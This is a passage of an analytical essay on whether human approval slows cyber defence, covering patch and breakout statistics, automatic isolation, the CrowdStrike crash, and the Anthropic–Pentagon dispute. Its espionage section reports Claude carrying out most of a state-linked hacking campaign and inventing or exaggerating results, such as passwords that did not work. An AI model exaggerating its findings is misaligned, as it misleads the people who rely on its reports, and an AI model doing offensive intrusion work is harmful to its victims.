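One of the first two rows is a mean and the other is a median, and they cover different flaws, so they do not show that intruders are 50 days ahead. Suppose intruders exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch comes out, a second 10 days after and a third 29 days after. The mean is seven days before the patch, but defenders who patched within a week would have been safe from two of the three.

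Nobody could have patched the first flaw in time, with or without an approval process. Such cases are common. CrowdStrike says intruders exploited 42 per cent of vulnerabilities before the public knew of them. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google's mean time to exploitation has fallen since 2018, when it was 63 days after the patch.

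Slow patching is dangerous for the remaining flaws. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that China-linked groups had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing code that demonstrated them. An organisation that takes 43 days to patch is six weeks too late. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) credits AI with cutting attackers' time from months to hours, but gives no measurements of the change.

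It is less clear how much of the 43 days is due to oversight. The median was 32 days a year earlier, and Verizon attributes the increase to the growing number of flaws, not to slower approvals. The organisations in its data had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that the US government lists as exploited by attackers, down from 38 per cent. If they have too few people to install patches, removing the need for a manager's approval will save little time.

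### The 27-second record

The fastest intruders spread through a network in 27 seconds, but the average was about 29 minutes. In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) use the 27-second figure to argue that people cannot oversee AI systems by reading alerts and cutting off access, and that software must enforce the rules instead. They are right that nobody could notice, assess and stop an intruder in 27 seconds, but a team that could isolate a computer within ten minutes would stop an intruder of average speed with 19 minutes to spare.

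That team would still lose to some intruders, but the 29-minute average does not show how many, because it could reflect many fast cases and a few very slow ones. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi have not tested their proposed system, which would itself pause ambiguous cases for a person to review.

Mandiant's 22 seconds is the median time between one criminal group breaking in and handing its access to another, such as a gang that encrypts files for ransom. In 2022 the median was more than eight hours. It has fallen because the first group often installs the second group's software during the break-in. The criminals have moved the work to an earlier stage, much as a commander does with pre-authorisation. A previous break-in was the starting point for 10 per cent of all the intrusions Mandiant investigated, and for 30 per cent of ransomware attacks.

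Other intruders are in no hurry. The median time before detection was 122 days in cases of espionage and of North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs. Mandiant says these cases largely explain why the overall median rose from 11 days to 14. When an intruder has gone unnoticed for four months, an hour's wait for permission makes little difference.

Detection time stops when somebody notices the intruders, so it leaves out any wait for permission to act against them. These figures show that the fastest criminals leave defenders little time, but not how often waiting for approval made defenders respond too late. Comparisons over time are also difficult because CrowdStrike's August report counts automated attacks that earlier editions left out (SiliconANGLE, *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink*, 2026).

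### Shortening the wait

Lohn suggests letting security staff make tactical decisions themselves, and approving a product line once so that new releases need no further application. He accepts that cutting bureaucracy creates technical and legal risks that some organisations will not want to take.

Another remedy is automatic isolation, in which security software immediately cuts a suspicious computer off from the network and a person decides later whether to reconnect it. Suppose an intrusion would cost a company $1 million and wrongly isolating a laptop would cost $200 in lost work. If isolation always stops the intrusion, isolating the laptop is worthwhile when the chance of a real intrusion is above one in 5,000. For a server whose interruption would cost $100,000, the chance has to be above one in ten. A company might therefore let the software isolate laptops without approval but require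 a person's approval before it isolates the server.

Rules can also make defenders faster by letting them concentrate on the most dangerous flaws. In June, CISA (2026), the agency that oversees security on US civilian government networks, ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them defer low-risk ones. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw if attackers are already using it, can automate the attack and can take control of a publicly exposed system with it. At one large agency, only 1 per cent of flaws fell into this group and 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

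Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, said on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. CISA gave agencies until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the timelines, so there is little evidence yet on whether they can.

David Mussington, another former CISA official, is more worried about organisations adopting AI too slowly. In a paper summarised in SC Media's *The deferral trap*, he argues that delay is risky because attackers improve in the meantime and defenders gain no experience with the tools. He wants faster adoption, but with auditable records and human judgement before any consequential action. Requiring human judgement could rule out automatic isolation when seconds matter most, unless setting the limits beforehand counts as that judgement.

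### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost the use of their systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand, which took days. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

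The update was supposed to help Falcon recognise a new attack technique. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, it made the software look for 21 pieces of data when the program supplied only 20. An automatic check should have rejected the update, but the check was also faulty. CrowdStrike then sent the update to everyone at once. Customers could choose to delay new versions of the main program, but that setting did not apply to this kind of update, so computers set to delay new versions crashed too.

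If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 per cent of computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The rest would have gone an extra hour without protection against one attack technique. Like the review by a second technician that Knight Capital skipped, this check would have taken very little effort. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive updates.

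The crash exposed a weakness in automatic approval of new releases. If every customer approves a supplier's updates in advance, one mistake reaches all of them at once, and none has time to learn from another's crash. Releasing updates in stages avoids much of this danger and keeps most of the speed. The crash does not prove that fast updates do more harm than good. CrowdStrike had issued many of them without a comparable failure, and nobody has counted the attacks they stopped.

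### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign that it had detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, at times making several requests a second.

The human operators chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation. For example, they approved the move from examining a network to breaking into it, and decided what data to take. So even a group that ignored its victims' rules still required human approval before its most serious steps.

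Claude also exaggerated its findings. It sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its claims, much as an Air Force officer would have to check ten AI-generated plans, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, and some outside researchers complained that it had published too little technical evidence for them to confirm it. The campaign was also unusual for its time. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. Models have improved since, so later intruders may need to do less checking.

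### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the NSA

Defenders can also fall behind when rules on their own side keep a better tool from them. Mythos, a more recent Anthropic model, is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic released a preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, and by June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. The limited release made it harder for intruders to get Mythos, but it also excluded most defenders. Each flaw these organisations found needs a patch, which adds to the backlog that Verizon blames for slow repairs.

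The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned the company's bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, not network defence. When Anthropic refused to allow use for "all lawful purposes", the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label more typical for firms suspected of ties to hostile governments, and told its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products too. A judge in California blocked one version of the designation in March, but an appeals court in Washington let the blacklist stand in April. Croxton (2026) reported in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the company lost its legal fight in September.

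Meanwhile the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, was reportedly using Mythos. Axios attributed this to two unnamed sources (*Scoop*, 2026), and Reuters could not immediately verify it (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). White House officials were also discussing wider government access with Anthropic, according to Axios (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). The *Financial Times* later reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA, which was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. According to TechSpot's summary, it was unclear whether these operations included live campaigns.

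DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 in June, after the White House imposed limits. But the NSA was still secretly testing Mythos on Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian networks in August, according to Antipov (2026) in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* ("The US military thought it had got rid of Anthropic"). That article appeared on a Russian security news site, a weak source for the NSA's secret work, though it fits the earlier reports.

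The Pentagon argues that the law and the government should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a supplier who can forbid lawful uses might fail commanders when they need it. Anthropic argues that current AI is not reliable enough to control weapons without people, and that mass surveillance of Americans threatens their liberties. It also called the designation legally unsound.

Neither of Anthropic's two bans covers protecting a network, so the blacklist and the White House limits obstructed the government's defenders more directly than the company's bans did. The Pentagon can reply that relying on a supplier it distrusts would be a greater danger in a crisis, but that is harder to accept if one of its own agencies kept using the model, as the reports suggest. The Pentagon had signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia by May, so NSA staff who lost Mythos 5 may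 have switched to another company's model. Nobody outside the government knows whether they worked more slowly afterwards.
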